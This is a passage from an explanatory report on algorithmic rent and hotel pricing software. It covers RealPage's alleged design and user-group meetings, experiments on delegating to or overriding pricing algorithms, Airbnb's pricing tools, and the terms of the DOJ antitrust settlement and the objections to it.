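Landlords also influenced the built-in rules together. RealPage held monthly "user group" meetings where competing landlords discussed possible changes to the software and often voted on them. In August 2020, an employee of the landlord Cortland emailed invitees to one of these meetings, asking them to support a change in how YieldStar calculated the number of leases a building needed. In March 2021, the group discussed how the software should calculate lease-expiration premiums. Several of the largest landlords had already tested AIRM before its release and given RealPage feedback on the design, so a small landlord who bought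 the software could get rules that its biggest competitors had helped to shape.

The same meetings covered how closely to follow the recommendations. In May 2021, someone asked the group whether the model was raising rents and whether they were following it. Over about 15 minutes, representatives of 15 landlords shared their plans for renewal increases and concessions. One from Willow Bridge asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation?" The question ended with a smiley and may have been a joke, but a landlord's own limits and approvals are supposed to prevent that kind of group decision.

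### Presets in other products

Vendors outside the rental market also choose numbers that the user appears to have chosen. Prostay's *Automated pricing with Autopilot* describes hotel software with three strategy levels. "Conservative" lets a room rate move by up to 5% a day, "Moderate", the default, by up to 15%, and "Aggressive" by up to 25%. After three days, a $150 room could cost at most about $174, $228 or $293 under these levels, in order.

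According to Prostay's help page, last checked in August 2026, hoteliers can change the daily limit only by changing the level, so they can't set it to 8%. The page also says that the software applies the limit without displaying it among the other guardrails. But captions on the same page contradict this. One mentions a slider that the chosen level overwrites, and another describes a screen that shows the 15% limit. Perhaps Prostay changed the software and didn't update every caption. If the slider exists, a hotelier who sets it to 8% and later selects Moderate gets a 15% limit without having asked for a wider one.

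The level can also defeat the purpose of the other settings. Prostay multiplies the effects of its pricing strategies. With the default values, a peak-season weekend with high occupancy gets increases of 25%, 15% and 10%, or about 58% combined, which would raise the $150 room to $237. The price would get there on the fourth day under Moderate but take ten days under Conservative, by which time a late surge in bookings might be over. Only the hotelier's ceiling keeps the room below $237 permanently.

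Some labels are misleading too. Prostay's software lets hoteliers mark a season as "High" or "Peak", but both apply the same peak multiplier (1.25 by default), though most hoteliers would expect different prices. The word "aggressive" also varies in meaning between products. In Prostay it means larger daily changes in either direction, while in RoomPriceGenie it means that prices climb more steeply as the hotel fills.

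The vendor's choices also affect hotels that approve each price. Prostay's software displays an estimated effect on revenue next to every suggestion. The estimate includes the money a discount loses on each room but leaves out revenue from the extra rooms it might fill. Suppose a hotel has eight empty rooms and the software suggests cutting the rate from $150 to $130. The screen shows a loss, but if the cut fills all eight rooms, the hotel takes in an extra $1,040. A busy manager who relies on the estimate will tend to accept increases and refuse cuts, even though no rule in the software favors either. Prostay explains this flaw and tells users to read the figure carefully.

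The repricing vendor that keeps prices within 20% of the seller's starting price has a firmer rule. Sellers can enter their own minimum, but the software won't go below the vendor's. In effect:

floor = max(seller's minimum, 0.8 × starting price)

Suppose a seller wants to clear out an item that started at $50 and enters a minimum of $30, but the software stops lowering the price at $40. If too few people buy at $40, the stock stays unsold, and the seller may blame the market because the settings page still shows a $30 minimum.

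Such a rule would have stopped the penny prices of 2014 even if the sellers' own minimums had vanished, provided the vendor's floor was a separate check that still worked. The vendor says openly that it uses the rule to protect itself. It will change the limit if a seller asks, though the seller has to know about the limit to ask.

### Designs that leave more to the user

Prostay's software also gives the hotelier more control than a single auto-accept switch would. She can set each pricing strategy to "Suggest Only" or "Auto-Apply". For example, she could let the weekend premium take effect automatically but keep approving changes based on occupancy, which she may understand better than the software does. By default, occupancy-based increases are 10% and decreases are 8%. This is a small bias toward higher prices, but unlike RealPage's governor, it consists of two visible numbers, and the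 hotel can make them equal.

She can also try a strategy without risk by running it on Suggest Only to see what it would recommend. Prostay recommends leaving the competitor strategy until last, after she has come to agree with what the others propose, because its inputs are the only ones she doesn't control. This introduction is gradual, like RealPage's 0% setting, but it depends on whether she agrees with the results.

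ApartmentIQ's Daylight lets landlords control several settings that RealPage allegedly controlled itself. Dorn explains that a landlord can enter a target for how many leases should end in each month, or have Daylight build one from public data on the neighborhood or on chosen competitors. A landlord can also exclude competitors' prices entirely and use a version of the model trained only on data from her own building.

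Daylight has an optional setting that lowers the rent on apartments that stay empty. By default, after 30 days, the software takes off 1% every seven days, up to 10%. For a $2,000 apartment, the discount reaches its maximum of $200 after roughly three months. The landlord can change the speed and the maximum, or leave the setting off.

ApartmentIQ still makes important choices. Daylight looks for the price that maximizes projected revenue over 12 months, so a landlord with another goal has to express it through the occupancy target and other settings. The software normally looks 84 days ahead, but the landlord can switch to an "aggressive" 28 days. The shorter period probably favors lower rents when apartments are hard to fill, because the software has less time to find a tenant. That would make "aggressive" mean nearly the opposite of what it means in RoomPriceGenie. A landlord who wants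 to treat a floor plan as part of another group has to ask ApartmentIQ's staff.

These descriptions come from the vendors. The government obtained RealPage's internal training documents, but nobody outside these other companies has obtained theirs. ApartmentIQ also offers pricing advisors, who cost extra after the trial period, and a help page wouldn't show whether they push landlords toward wider limits.

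RealPage now advertises AIRM under the heading "User-Controlled Decision Making" and also offers advisors who work with landlords to configure the software for each building's strategy. A landlord who enters a 3% limit because her advisor suggested it has formally set the limit herself. Daylight's price history records the recommended rent next to the one the landlord used. A similar record for settings would help her employer see who proposed each number, what it was before, and what evidence there was for the change.

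## What experiments show about keeping control

RealPage's advisors allegedly started reluctant landlords on auto-accept with limits of 0%, so the property manager still made every decision. This tactic relies on people being more willing to adopt pricing software if they can still refuse its prices. Laboratory evidence supports this, but it also shows that people can earn less by refusing those prices.

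### Overriding a colluding algorithm

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 people in laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam run imaginary firms. Two firms sold the same product, and in each round both picked a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices matched, and none would pay more than 4. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 a round. If one cut its price to 3 while the other stayed at 4, the cheaper firm earned 180 that round and its rival earned nothing. Everyone played five games, the longest lasting 56 rounds.

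A hundred participants set their own prices. Another hundred could hand pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, with no way to step in. The last hundred could have the algorithm fill in recommended prices, then accept or replace each one.

The algorithm had learned in simulations to collude by keeping its price high as long as the other firm did too. It charges 4 if both firms charged 4 in the previous round. If either firm charges a different price, the algorithm charges 1 until both have charged 1 in the same round, and then it returns to 4. Participants practiced against it for 15 rounds and saw what earlier users had earned.

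On average, 53% of participants handed their pricing to the algorithm when that meant giving up all control, while 82% took its recommendations when they could override them. Use of the algorithm declined over the five games in both groups.

The table shows the average market price, which is the lower of the two firms' prices.

| Participants could | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Only set prices themselves | 2.52 | 3.12 |
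| Hand over pricing for the whole game | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Take recommendations and override them | 2.09 | 2.22 |

The algorithm raised prices only under full delegation, and only at first, although Normann and colleagues had expected it to raise them in both groups. When both firms delegated, the price stayed at 4, but often only one firm delegated. In 44 of 127 such pairs, the person without the algorithm undercut it, joined it at 1 for a round, and then undercut it again. The undercutter earned 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, which is less than the 120 a round from charging 4. The firm that had delegated averaged 21 a round, compared with 90 where the opponent didn't do this. Normann and colleagues think the undercutters wanted to beat their opponents more than they wanted the money, and that losing this way put people off delegating again.

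Overrides lowered prices for a different reason. People overrode the recommendation to charge 4, usually by charging less. They also overrode the recommendation to charge 1, and this kept the price down even though it looks generous. In the example below, both sellers receive recommendations.

| Round | Recommended price | Seller A charges | Seller B charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
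| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Seller A undercuts in the first round, so the algorithm recommends 1 to both sellers. Seller B ignores this and charges 4, hoping to restart cooperation. But the algorithm returns to 4 only after both sellers have charged 1 in the same round, so it recommends 1 again. In round 3, A raises its price to restore cooperation, just as B gives up and lowers its own. The market price averages 2 over the five rounds. If both had followed the recommendation in round 2, it would have averaged 3.2.

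In the experiment, when the recommended price was 1, participants charged more 32% to 43% of the time, depending on the game. Runs of low recommendations lasted 1.9 rounds on average, though one lasted 21. When both firms in a pair took recommendations, each earned about 69 per round, compared with 120 when both delegated fully. Sellers therefore earned less by keeping control, although their customers paid less.

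This doesn't mean that overrides would lower rents. The recommendations worked only if both sellers followed a particular sequence, and a property manager who refuses a $50 increase doesn't disrupt that kind of sequence. The participants also didn't set limits. The experiment compares approving each price with unlimited delegation, which is riskier than auto-accept with a floor and a ceiling.

### Control, or the feeling of it

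In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people are more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. According to Normann and colleagues, who cite the study to explain their own results, these users changed the forecasts often and made them less accurate.

If being able to make a slight adjustment is enough to persuade people to use the software, it may give them only the feeling of control. How much actual control they have depends on how large the software's errors are. Suppose the manager of the example building can change any recommendation by up to 1%. When the software recommends $2,050 and the right rent is $2,035, she can correct the error completely. When the right rent is $1,900, she can lower the price only to $2,029.50, which is still $129.50 too high. She might be equally willing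 to use the software in both cases, so her willingness is weak evidence of how much control she has.

*The Limits of Centralized Pricing in Online Marketplaces* (Filippas, Jagabathula and Sundararajan, 2021) describes a test of a much wider adjustment on a platform where people rent out their own cars. About 70% of the owners changed their price at most once a month, and many cars stood idle. The platform built software to set prices and randomly assigned owners to three groups. One group kept full control over prices, another lost all control, and the third could raise or lower the software's prices by up to 30%.

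| Change compared with owners who kept full control | No control | Adjustment of up to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +53.2% | Slightly smaller increase |
| Revenue per rented hour | −26.2% | −12.9% |
| Revenue per mile driven | −36.1% | −23.3% |
| Revenue per rental | −15% | −2.5% |

Higher revenue didn't necessarily leave owners better off, because the software charged less and rented the cars out for longer. Suppose a car used to earn $1,000 a month from 100 hours at $10. With the changes in the middle column, it earns $1,532 from about 208 hours at $7.38. If wear, cleaning and dealing with renters cost the owner more than about $5 an hour, she makes less profit than before. The platform couldn't see these costs, which differ from owner to owner.

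Owners who lost all control left the platform at a 30.5% higher rate than those who kept control. They also made their cars available 18.9% less and canceled 19.8% more bookings. Owners with the 30% adjustment reacted in the same ways, but less strongly. Filippas and colleagues report a 50.7% difference in exits, which presumably means the increase in exits was about half as large.

The adjustment gave these owners real control, since revenue per hour fell only half as much. But just 41.8% of them had raised their prices by the end of the experiment. The others may have found the software's prices acceptable, as Filippas and colleagues suggest, or they may have stayed partly because they liked knowing they could change the prices. A fourth group with an adjustment of only 2% would have helped separate these explanations. If those owners had been just as willing to stay, the feeling of control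 would have mattered more than the control itself.

The limit restricted the owner, not the software. An owner could shift the software's prices up or down by as much as 30%, as a landlord might take $40 off every recommendation to correct a known bias. The platform had planned to take over pricing completely, but after the trial it gave every owner in that market the 30% adjustment instead. Over the next year and a half, owners set prices 3–6% above the software's on average, so most probably never came near the limit.

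### Writing the rules in advance

People who supervise software through settings have to decide what it should do before they know what will happen. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, tested how well people do this and how easily a vendor can influence them. They analyzed the choices of 966 people who were recruited online, matched in fixed pairs, and asked to design pricing rules for an imaginary marketplace. In each of five games, the pair's rules competed against each other for 50 rounds, during which the participants could not intervene. They could revise their rules between games.

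Two sellers took turns changing their prices, which had to stay between 2 and 10. In each round, the seller with the lower price sold one unit, with ties broken at random. A participant chose a starting price, a rule for setting her price if she had made the last sale and another rule if she hadn't. She also chose whether to use the minimum, the maximum or her current price when a rule produced a price outside the limits. She couldn't change the limits themselves.

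This last choice can more than double the average price. Suppose both sellers start at 10 and always charge one less than the other. After eight price changes, the market price is down to 2, and the next seller's rule calls for a price of 1. If both sellers chose to go to the minimum, they share the sales at 2 for the rest of the game. If both chose to keep the current price, one stays at 3 and sells nothing, while the other sells at 2 every round. If both chose to go to the maximum, the seller whose turn it is jumps to 10, the other follows to 9, and the undercutting starts again. The price then averages just over 5.

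Participants rarely came up with this kind of cycle themselves, but when the dashboard offered it as one of three ready-made rules, it made up 30.2% of the rules they used.

Hillenbrand and colleagues compared six versions of the dashboard, which allowed the same rules and differed only in their advice and shortcuts. The last column of the table shows how many of the rules were *tit-for-tat*, which broadly means keeping the price after a sale and matching the other seller's price after losing a sale.

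| Version of the dashboard | Average market price | Tit-for-tat rules |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 3.43 | 8.1% |
| Neutral chatbot | 3.52 | 6.5% |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 | 12.4% |
| Warning, and a chatbot that favored cooperation | 4.15 | 6.5% |
| Warning, and a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 | 23.3% |
| Warning, and a button that filled in tit-for-tat | 5.28 | 40.0% |

The neutral chatbot had no statistically significant effect on prices, but all the other versions raised them. Participants given the warning read that constant undercutting could leave everyone worse off, along with a suggestion to start with a high price. Without advice, 34.7% of the rules undercut the other seller or kept lowering the participant's own price. With the warning alone, the share fell to 25.1%. Higher starting prices explained much of the rise in market prices.

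Some of the increase occurred because both sellers had received the same advice. To measure how much, Hillenbrand and colleagues used a computer to play the rules from the first game against rules that other people had designed without advice. The rules from the group with the tit-for-tat button still raised the average price by 0.63. A vendor could therefore raise prices somewhat even if only one of two competitors used its dashboard.

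All six groups had the same formal control, yet the button group's prices were 54% higher than those of the group without advice. This supports the concern about landlords who enter a limit because an advisor suggested it. However, the advice also served the participants' interests, because higher market prices meant higher bonuses. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a vendor could as easily persuade users to choose settings that cost them money.

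Hillenbrand and colleagues also had language models design the rules. When both sellers were models that reasoned at length before answering, the average price was 5.20, about the same as in the button group.

### Airbnb's two pricing tools

Airbnb has offered its hosts both kinds of supervision since 2015. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020) describe the two tools in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*. Price Tips suggests a price for each night, which takes effect only if the host accepts it. Smart Pricing, launched five months later, changes prices automatically within a minimum and maximum the host sets. Both tools take their recommendations from the same model.

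It is hard to find out how many hosts use Smart Pricing. An Airbnb spokesperson told Tech Brew (2021) that the number of active American listings using it had grown by more than 50% in three years, but this doesn't show what share of all listings used it. *Welfare Effects of Self-Preferencing by a Platform* (2025) indirectly estimates that 16.7% of the hosts in its data use it, counting a host as a user if she changes her prices daily and has a low-priced listing. Since 52% of hosts met the first condition, the estimate depends heavily on the second. The method therefore leaves out hosts who use Smart Pricing for expensive homes and includes owners of cheap ones who use another company's software.

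Hosts have good reason to be wary of the tool, because Airbnb earns a share of each booking and so gains from higher revenue even when the host's costs rise too. Huang (2021), in *Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies*, estimates that hosting guests for an extra night costs the median host in San Francisco $37, mostly in time. Suppose the chance of a booking falls steadily from 100% at $0 to 0% at $300. Revenue is then highest at a price of $150, but a host with a cost of $37 makes the most profit at $168.50.

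A minimum of $168.50 would correct the price on this night, but it has the same weakness as a ceiling on rents that are too high. It wouldn't raise the price on busy nights, when the software charges $200 and she would prefer $218, and it would prevent price cuts on quiet nights, when the most profitable price may be $130.

Huang proposes that hosts choose the base price and Airbnb decide how prices vary around it from night to night. In his simulation of the San Francisco market, this split removes nearly all the losses from hosts' poor pricing, while giving Airbnb full control leaves most hosts worse off than setting their own prices. These results come from a model rather than a trial, but the design resembles the adjustment that made car owners less inclined to leave.

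Better tools alone may not lead hosts to vary their prices. In 2019, Airbnb let hosts set a discount once and have it apply automatically as a date approached, but most still didn't vary their prices this way. Huang estimates that about half of them find such pricing too difficult, no matter how easy the software is to use. These hosts might also struggle to judge a recommendation for each night or to choose a sensible minimum price.

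The evidence on earnings is mixed. *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (Zhang, Mehta and colleagues, 2021) used the launch of Airbnb's Smart Pricing as a natural experiment. Tech Brew reported that the racial gap in earnings shrank by 71% among hosts who adopted it. But Black hosts were 41% less likely to adopt it, so the overall gap widened. Kim (2020) estimated from a model of hosts' decisions that using Airbnb's algorithm often reduces their profit. Both findings can be true because a host can take in more money and still make less profit. But hosts chose whether to use the tool, so neither study shows how it would affect a host picked at random.

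There doesn't seem to be a published figure for how often a host's minimum overrides a lower price from Airbnb's Smart Pricing. Without one, we would learn little about hosts' control from even an exact adoption rate. One Smart Pricing user might have a $140 minimum that overrides the model on 300 nights a year, so she charges a nearly fixed price that she chose. Another might have a $60 minimum that never takes effect, so the model sets her price except when her maximum overrides it.

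### The missing trial

Airbnb could compare limits with approval directly by randomly assigning new hosts to Smart Pricing or Price Tips. No published study appears to have done this, for Airbnb or any other pricing software. The experiments reported by Holtz and colleagues changed Airbnb's fees and its pricing model, but not how hosts supervised the model.

In a useful trial, one group would set limits and the other would approve each price, both with the same software and information. The main measure should be how close the final prices come to the ones users want, which revenue alone wouldn't show. Researchers could find out what users want with the same kind of blind random checks suggested earlier for landlords.

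The researchers should also plant errors and record who notices them and how soon. They could add 0.2% to the recommendation every day, compare a building with unsuitable competitors, or make one price jump by 20%. To protect customers, they could use a realistic simulation or stop the wrong prices before publication. If one group catches 50% of the errors and the other 40%, the trial would need about 390 planted errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if each person reviews several.

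The length of a trial matters as well, and so does the time people spend updating their limits. A two-week trial would favor both methods, because the limits would be new and the reviewers wouldn't be tired yet. A year-long trial would show whether the limits go out of date and whether the reviewers start approving every price.

The analysis has to include people who stop using the software. In the experiment by Normann and colleagues, the option to override the algorithm changed how many people used it at all. If the researchers compared only the users who stayed, they could attribute results to the design that were actually due to differences between the users.

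Experimenters should assign whole groups of competing listings to the same design, because a host who raises her price sends guests to her neighbors. When Airbnb tested a model that suggested higher prices on average, it assigned some listings individually and others in groups of similar listings. The individually assigned listings lost a statistically significant number of bookings. The estimated loss among grouped listings was smaller and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. In a larger test of fees, however, Holtz and colleagues attributed about a third of the apparent effect to bookings and prices at competing listings.

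Finally, the trial should vary the starting settings. Half of the users who set limits could begin with a preset of 3% a day and half with an empty box. If most users given the preset still had 3% at the end, while the others had chosen a wide range of numbers, the vendor's preset would largely determine how much the software could do without the users.

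## What courts and regulators required

The government's case against RealPage concerned the design of its software as well as its use of rival landlords' data, so part of the settlement sets rules for how the software works. The two sides proposed the settlement on November 24, 2025, and Dixon reported on May 19, 2026, that a federal judge in North Carolina had approved it. The terms below come from the November proposal. The approved terms may differ, because the Justice Department's *Stipulation and Order*, filed with the proposal, allowed the two sides to agree in writing on an amended version before the court entered the judgment.

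The table sets the main design rules beside the features the government had complained about.

| Feature | Alleged design | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-accept | Preset limits of 3% a day and 8% a week | Each user must set the limits |
| Governor | Passed on increases but held back many cuts | Equal percentage limits up and down, chosen by the user |
| Market range | Recommendations could exceed the maximum but never go below the minimum | The user can let them go as far below the minimum as they go above the maximum |
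| Lease target | The software lowered it when demand was weak | The software can't lower it, except by rounding |
| Sold-out rule | Recommended the highest rent that competitors charged | Only the building's own information counts |
| Refusals | Managers had to refuse one at a time and explain why | RealPage can't discourage or impede them |
| Acceptances | Advisors worked to increase them | RealPage can't require or reward them |

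RealPage had to stop rewarding acceptances as soon as the court entered an interim order. It had 180 days from then to change the software.

### Limits that the user sets

The judgment requires landlords to "individually set" the auto-accept limits. The Department of Justice says in one place that the landlord must set the limits herself, and in another only that users must be able to configure the feature individually. A pre-filled limit of 3% would satisfy the second version but perhaps not the first, which is closer to the judgment's wording. Neither version caps the limits, so a landlord can type in 50% and let nearly every recommendation through.

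The Department of Justice requires the governor to use equal percentages in both directions. If the landlord chooses 3% and yesterday's recommendation was $2,050, today's can be anything from $1,988.50 to $2,111.50. In the earlier example of a slow season, the best rent had fallen to $2,000, but the governor recommended the recent average of $2,040. Both rents are within this range, so equal percentages wouldn't remove that bias.

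It is unclear whether the settlement forbids the substitution in some other way, because it defines the governor only as a percentage limit on daily changes. A court could read the rule more broadly, since RealPage agreed that judges should interpret the settlement in light of its purpose of restoring competition. RealPage also agreed that judges can hold it in contempt even if a provision isn't completely clear.

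The governor also measures its limit from yesterday's recommendation, not from yesterday's rent. Suppose the software recommended $2,100 yesterday and the manager kept the rent at $2,000. With a 3% limit, today's recommendation can't be lower than $2,037. If the right rent is still $2,000, today's recommendation will be too high, and the software can't recommend $2,000 until tomorrow.

The equal-percentage requirement doesn't apply to auto-accept. A landlord could let increases of up to 5% pass automatically but only cuts of up to 1%. A recommended increase of 3% would then take effect at once, while a 3% cut would need approval. She could also do the reverse, which would be a sensible precaution if she suspected the software was biased toward high rents. But she can't set the governor unevenly, even to counteract a bias she has measured.

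If competitors' rents produce a range of $1,900 to $2,300 and the software can exceed the top by 10%, it can recommend up to $2,530. Under the rule on the market range, the landlord must then be able to let it go 10% below the bottom, to $1,710. RealPage only has to offer this option, so the old minimum could still apply if the landlord never opens that part of the settings.

This matters for the ban on lowering lease targets. In the slow-season example, the landlord needed ten new leases and could get them only at $1,800, below the market minimum of $1,900. The software can no longer reduce her target to eight. If she has allowed recommendations up to 6% below the minimum, it can recommend $1,800 and fill the apartments. If she hasn't, no permitted rent would get her ten leases, and the settlement doesn't specify what the software should recommend instead. She would sign eight leases at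 either $1,900 or $2,050, so a program that maximizes revenue would still choose $2,050.

The sold-out rule is simpler. RealPage's older formula, 95% of the highest rent the building had recently achieved, would comply.

None of the design rules mentions the premiums on leases that end in crowded months. RealPage can no longer use competitors' confidential vacancy data to calculate these premiums, but it can apparently keep adding them without offering matching discounts.

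### Refusing a recommendation

The settlement bars any product that "prohibits, disincentivizes, or impedes in any way" the refusal of a recommendation. This seems to rule out a button that accepts every recommendation at once if managers have to refuse them one by one. It also seems to rule out RealPage's demand for a written business reason for refusing.

The Department of Justice made one exception, which lets landlords record their refusals in the software. A landlord's head office can still ask for an explanation of every refusal and have a regional manager read it. Ten refusals would then take the manager of the example building as much work as before, though her employer, not the vendor, would require it. Such records are useful for finding out when refusals help.

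The ban on incentives is similarly limited. RealPage can't give a landlord a discount for accepting recommendations or pay its advisors to get them accepted, but a landlord can still reward her own staff for following the software. An advisor who thinks a recommendation is right can presumably still advise a landlord to accept it, as long as RealPage gives him no incentive to do so.

These rules make refusing easier, but they don't give the reviewer more time or better information. Garcia and colleagues attributed the hotel managers' inaction largely to the effort of changing prices. Even when refusing is as easy as accepting, a busy property manager may still click "accept" ten times.

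### Advice and identical limits

RealPage's pricing advisors can still discuss rents and software settings with each landlord separately, provided they rely only on public data and that landlord's own data. Suppose an advisor with 20 clients in one city sees advertised rents rising and suggests a daily limit of 4% to each client. If all 20 enter that number, their limits will be identical, even though each landlord set her own and nobody saw anyone else's data.

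The dashboard experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues suggests that such advice can strongly affect prices, since participants with the same formal freedom set much higher prices when a button offered them a ready-made rule. An auditor could look for this effect in rents by checking whether landlords with the same advisor have more similar limits than landlords with different ones. The settlement doesn't require this comparison. Advisors must declare every year, under penalty of perjury, that they haven't passed on rivals' confidential data, but they don't have to report which limits they suggested.

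The settlement treats a landlord's settings as competitively sensitive, so RealPage's pricing software can't show one landlord another's limits, even in an anonymous average. For example, it can't display a message such as "most buildings near you use 3%". Some landlords would find that benchmark helpful, particularly if the field for their limit now starts empty, but it would also make their limits more similar.

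An advisor who knows the settings of all 20 clients can't forget them. If he suggests 4% to the last client because the other 19 use it, he breaks the rule, but his advice looks the same as if he had worked out 4% from public data.

RealPage can also continue its user-group meetings, but they may not include discussion of pricing strategies or of market trends drawn from confidential data. Its antitrust compliance officer, or someone else with antitrust training, must attend every meeting. If a participant raises a forbidden topic, the officer has 30 days to give the government the names of those present and the documents they saw. The settlement still allows discussion of how the software works, which will sometimes be hard to distinguish from discussion of pricing strategies. In 2021, for example, the group discussed how the software should calculate lease-expiration premiums, a technical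 question that also affects what tenants pay.

### What the landlords agreed to

The government sued six landlords along with RealPage. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*, a list of filings in the case, Cortland settled in January 2025, Greystar in August and LivCor in December. The department proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge in July 2026 and has also proposed one with Pinnacle, a property manager.

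The landlords' settlements also restrict settings, in one respect more strictly. Under its settlement with the Department of Justice, LivCor can't use another vendor's software if it contains a price floor or a limit on price cuts, unless LivCor selected that floor or limit manually and didn't base it on other owners' confidential data. LivCor therefore starts with no floor, whereas a RealPage customer may start with one and have to adjust it. LivCor's terms contain no matching rule about increases, so a vendor could build in a 5% cap on increases but not on cuts.

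LivCor can get around this by using any RealPage product that complies with RealPage's own settlement. It could therefore accept a preset market minimum from RealPage that it would have to refuse from a smaller vendor whose product met only the landlord rules. Other vendors must certify that their software satisfies one set of rules or the other, while RealPage's products need no certificate once the court has entered its judgment.

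These restrictions don't apply to floors in LivCor's own software, which mainly has to follow rules about data. That is reasonable because a landlord that designs its own floor is making its own decision. Willow Bridge's terms add that if the company licenses its pricing program, RaMi, to others, RaMi must meet the same standards as any other vendor's software.

Willow Bridge manages buildings for other owners, and its settlement lets either the manager or the owner choose the floor. A person must choose it manually, but the same person can do so for several competitors. For example, if Willow Bridge runs two competing buildings with different owners, one employee can enter a floor of $1,900 for both, as long as neither figure draws on the other owner's confidential data.

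Both companies also agreed not to ask rivals for confidential information, share it with them, or use rivals' confidential information when setting rents. Because settings count as confidential, the ban covers requests like one from 2018, when Willow Bridge's director asked her counterpart at Greystar how the company used auto-accept. The landlords also can't agree with each other to use a particular product or feature.

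LivCor settled separately with nine states, including North Carolina and California. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice* (2026) sets out the terms, and MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reported a $7 million payment.

### Objections to the settlement

Common Dreams reported that RealPage paid the federal government nothing. It also quoted Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, who responded to the government's announcement by saying that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing.

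His complaint is partly valid for the market range. RealPage can still calculate the range from publicly advertised rents. If the cheapest buildings in a neighborhood advertise higher rents, the minimum in their competitors' software also rises, much as it did with confidential data. But each landlord can now let recommendations go below that minimum.

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, made the most detailed case against the settlement. It objected mainly that RealPage can still give competing landlords a common set of pricing rules, which can raise rents even without confidential data. In its example, RealPage recommends an arbitrary 20% increase to every landlord in a market. Each landlord knows the others have probably received similar advice, so each feels safe raising rents by 10%.

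If the software recommends $2,400 for apartments that rent for $2,000 and every landlord charges $2,200, rents rise by $200 even though no landlord has accepted the recommendation and nobody has impeded a refusal. A 3% cap on daily increases would delay the $2,400 recommendation until the seventh day but wouldn't prevent it. The design rules protect a manager's right to refuse a recommended price, but they don't limit its influence on the price she enters instead. The example doesn't establish that RealPage would recommend such an increase, or that landlords would trust each other enough to adopt half of it, since any one of them could fill her building by staying at $2,000.

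The settlement restricts common rules in one case. When a building has too little history, RealPage can use an artificial curve, made without any lease data, to estimate how renters respond to price, but it can't use the same curve for competing owners in the same metropolitan area. Buildings with enough history get their own curves, though the same program still turns those curves into rents.

The American Antitrust Institute also objects that a landlord can collect a rival's confidential figures herself and enter them into RealPage's software. The institute is right that the software can use them to calculate her rents, which contradicts the government's assurance that recommendations will rest only on public data and the owner's own data. But it appears to be mistaken in saying that RealPage can train its models on such figures. The settlement bans that use, and the exception for data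 at least 12 months old covers only what RealPage gets from other owners, not what a landlord enters about her rivals. RealPage also can't show one landlord's entries to another.

Another objection is that the central ban on competitors' data is ambiguous. The settlement distinguishes between a "subject property", which the software prices, and an "unaffiliated property", which has a different owner. If "subject property" means every building that uses the software, the ban would cover only buildings that don't use it, and RealPage could go on pooling its customers' data. The institute concedes that another definition in the settlement supports a broader ban, as does the government's explanation. A court would probably reject the narrow reading, but a ruling might take years. The institute points out that the government went back to court in 2020 to clarify a settlement with Ticketmaster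 that it had considered clear in 2010.

The government received eight public comments. In its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), published on May 8, the Justice Department stood by the settlement, and the judge had approved the settlement by May 19. The institute had also asked for continued monitoring of rents in the affected cities. Monitoring is worthwhile because the settlement lets the government return to court for five years to seek stronger terms if the existing ones haven't fully repaired the harm it alleged.

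### Who checks the software

A monitor, whom the government selects and RealPage pays, can interview employees, inspect the code and obtain documents on how the software sets rents. The monitor serves for three years from the approval of a work plan, and the government can add up to 18 months, either immediately afterward or later. The settlement lasts seven years unless the government ends it after four. If it runs the full seven, there would be no monitor for at least two and a half years, and compliance during that time would depend on RealPage's own audits and certificates and on government inspections.

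The monitor's first report is due six months after the government approves a work plan. If the court appointed a monitor on the day Dixon reported the approval, and drafting and comments on the plan took the full time allowed, the report would be due around the start of January 2027. It may never become public, because the monitor and the government can share it only within the executive branch, except in legal proceedings or where the law requires disclosure. A landlord who wants to know whether the governor still favors increases would therefore have to test it herself, for instance by running the random checks described earlier.

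### Freedom to refuse as a legal defense

The settlement doesn't decide whether RealPage's old design was illegal. The two sides proposed it before the court had ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case, according to Paul, Weiss' *Practical Takeaways From the DOJ's Algorithmic Pricing Settlement*. Lawyers still treat it as guidance for other vendors. Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* warns that auto-accept, guardrails, and price floors and ceilings may all attract scrutiny, and advises companies to design features that support the client's decisions rather than replace them.

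Vendors of pricing software often answer scrutiny by pointing out that customers can refuse any price it recommends. This argument helped in Gibson v. Cendyn, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in August 2025. Guests had sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that licensed the same pricing software. On appeal, they no longer claimed that the hotels had conspired with each other, only that the separate licenses together had raised room rates. The court ruled against them. The licenses didn't require any hotel to charge the recommended price, and the guests didn't allege that the software shared confidential information among the hotels. The American Antitrust Institute had filed a brief supporting the guests.

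A federal judge in Seattle had taken a different view in December 2024, refusing to dismiss a case that rested on other allegations. Renters claimed that landlords gave confidential data to Yardi, another maker of rent-setting software, on the understanding that their competitors would do the same and that all of them would use the resulting prices. Yardi denies using confidential data in this way. The judge held that such an agreement, if the renters could prove it, would be price fixing, which is illegal whatever its effect on the market.

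The government had filed a statement in the Yardi case arguing that competitors can break the law by agreeing on starting prices, even if they often depart from them. It had a precedent from 1960, when the Ninth Circuit ruled against Plymouth dealers in northern California who had agreed on a list price for cars, even though they mostly used it to start bargaining.

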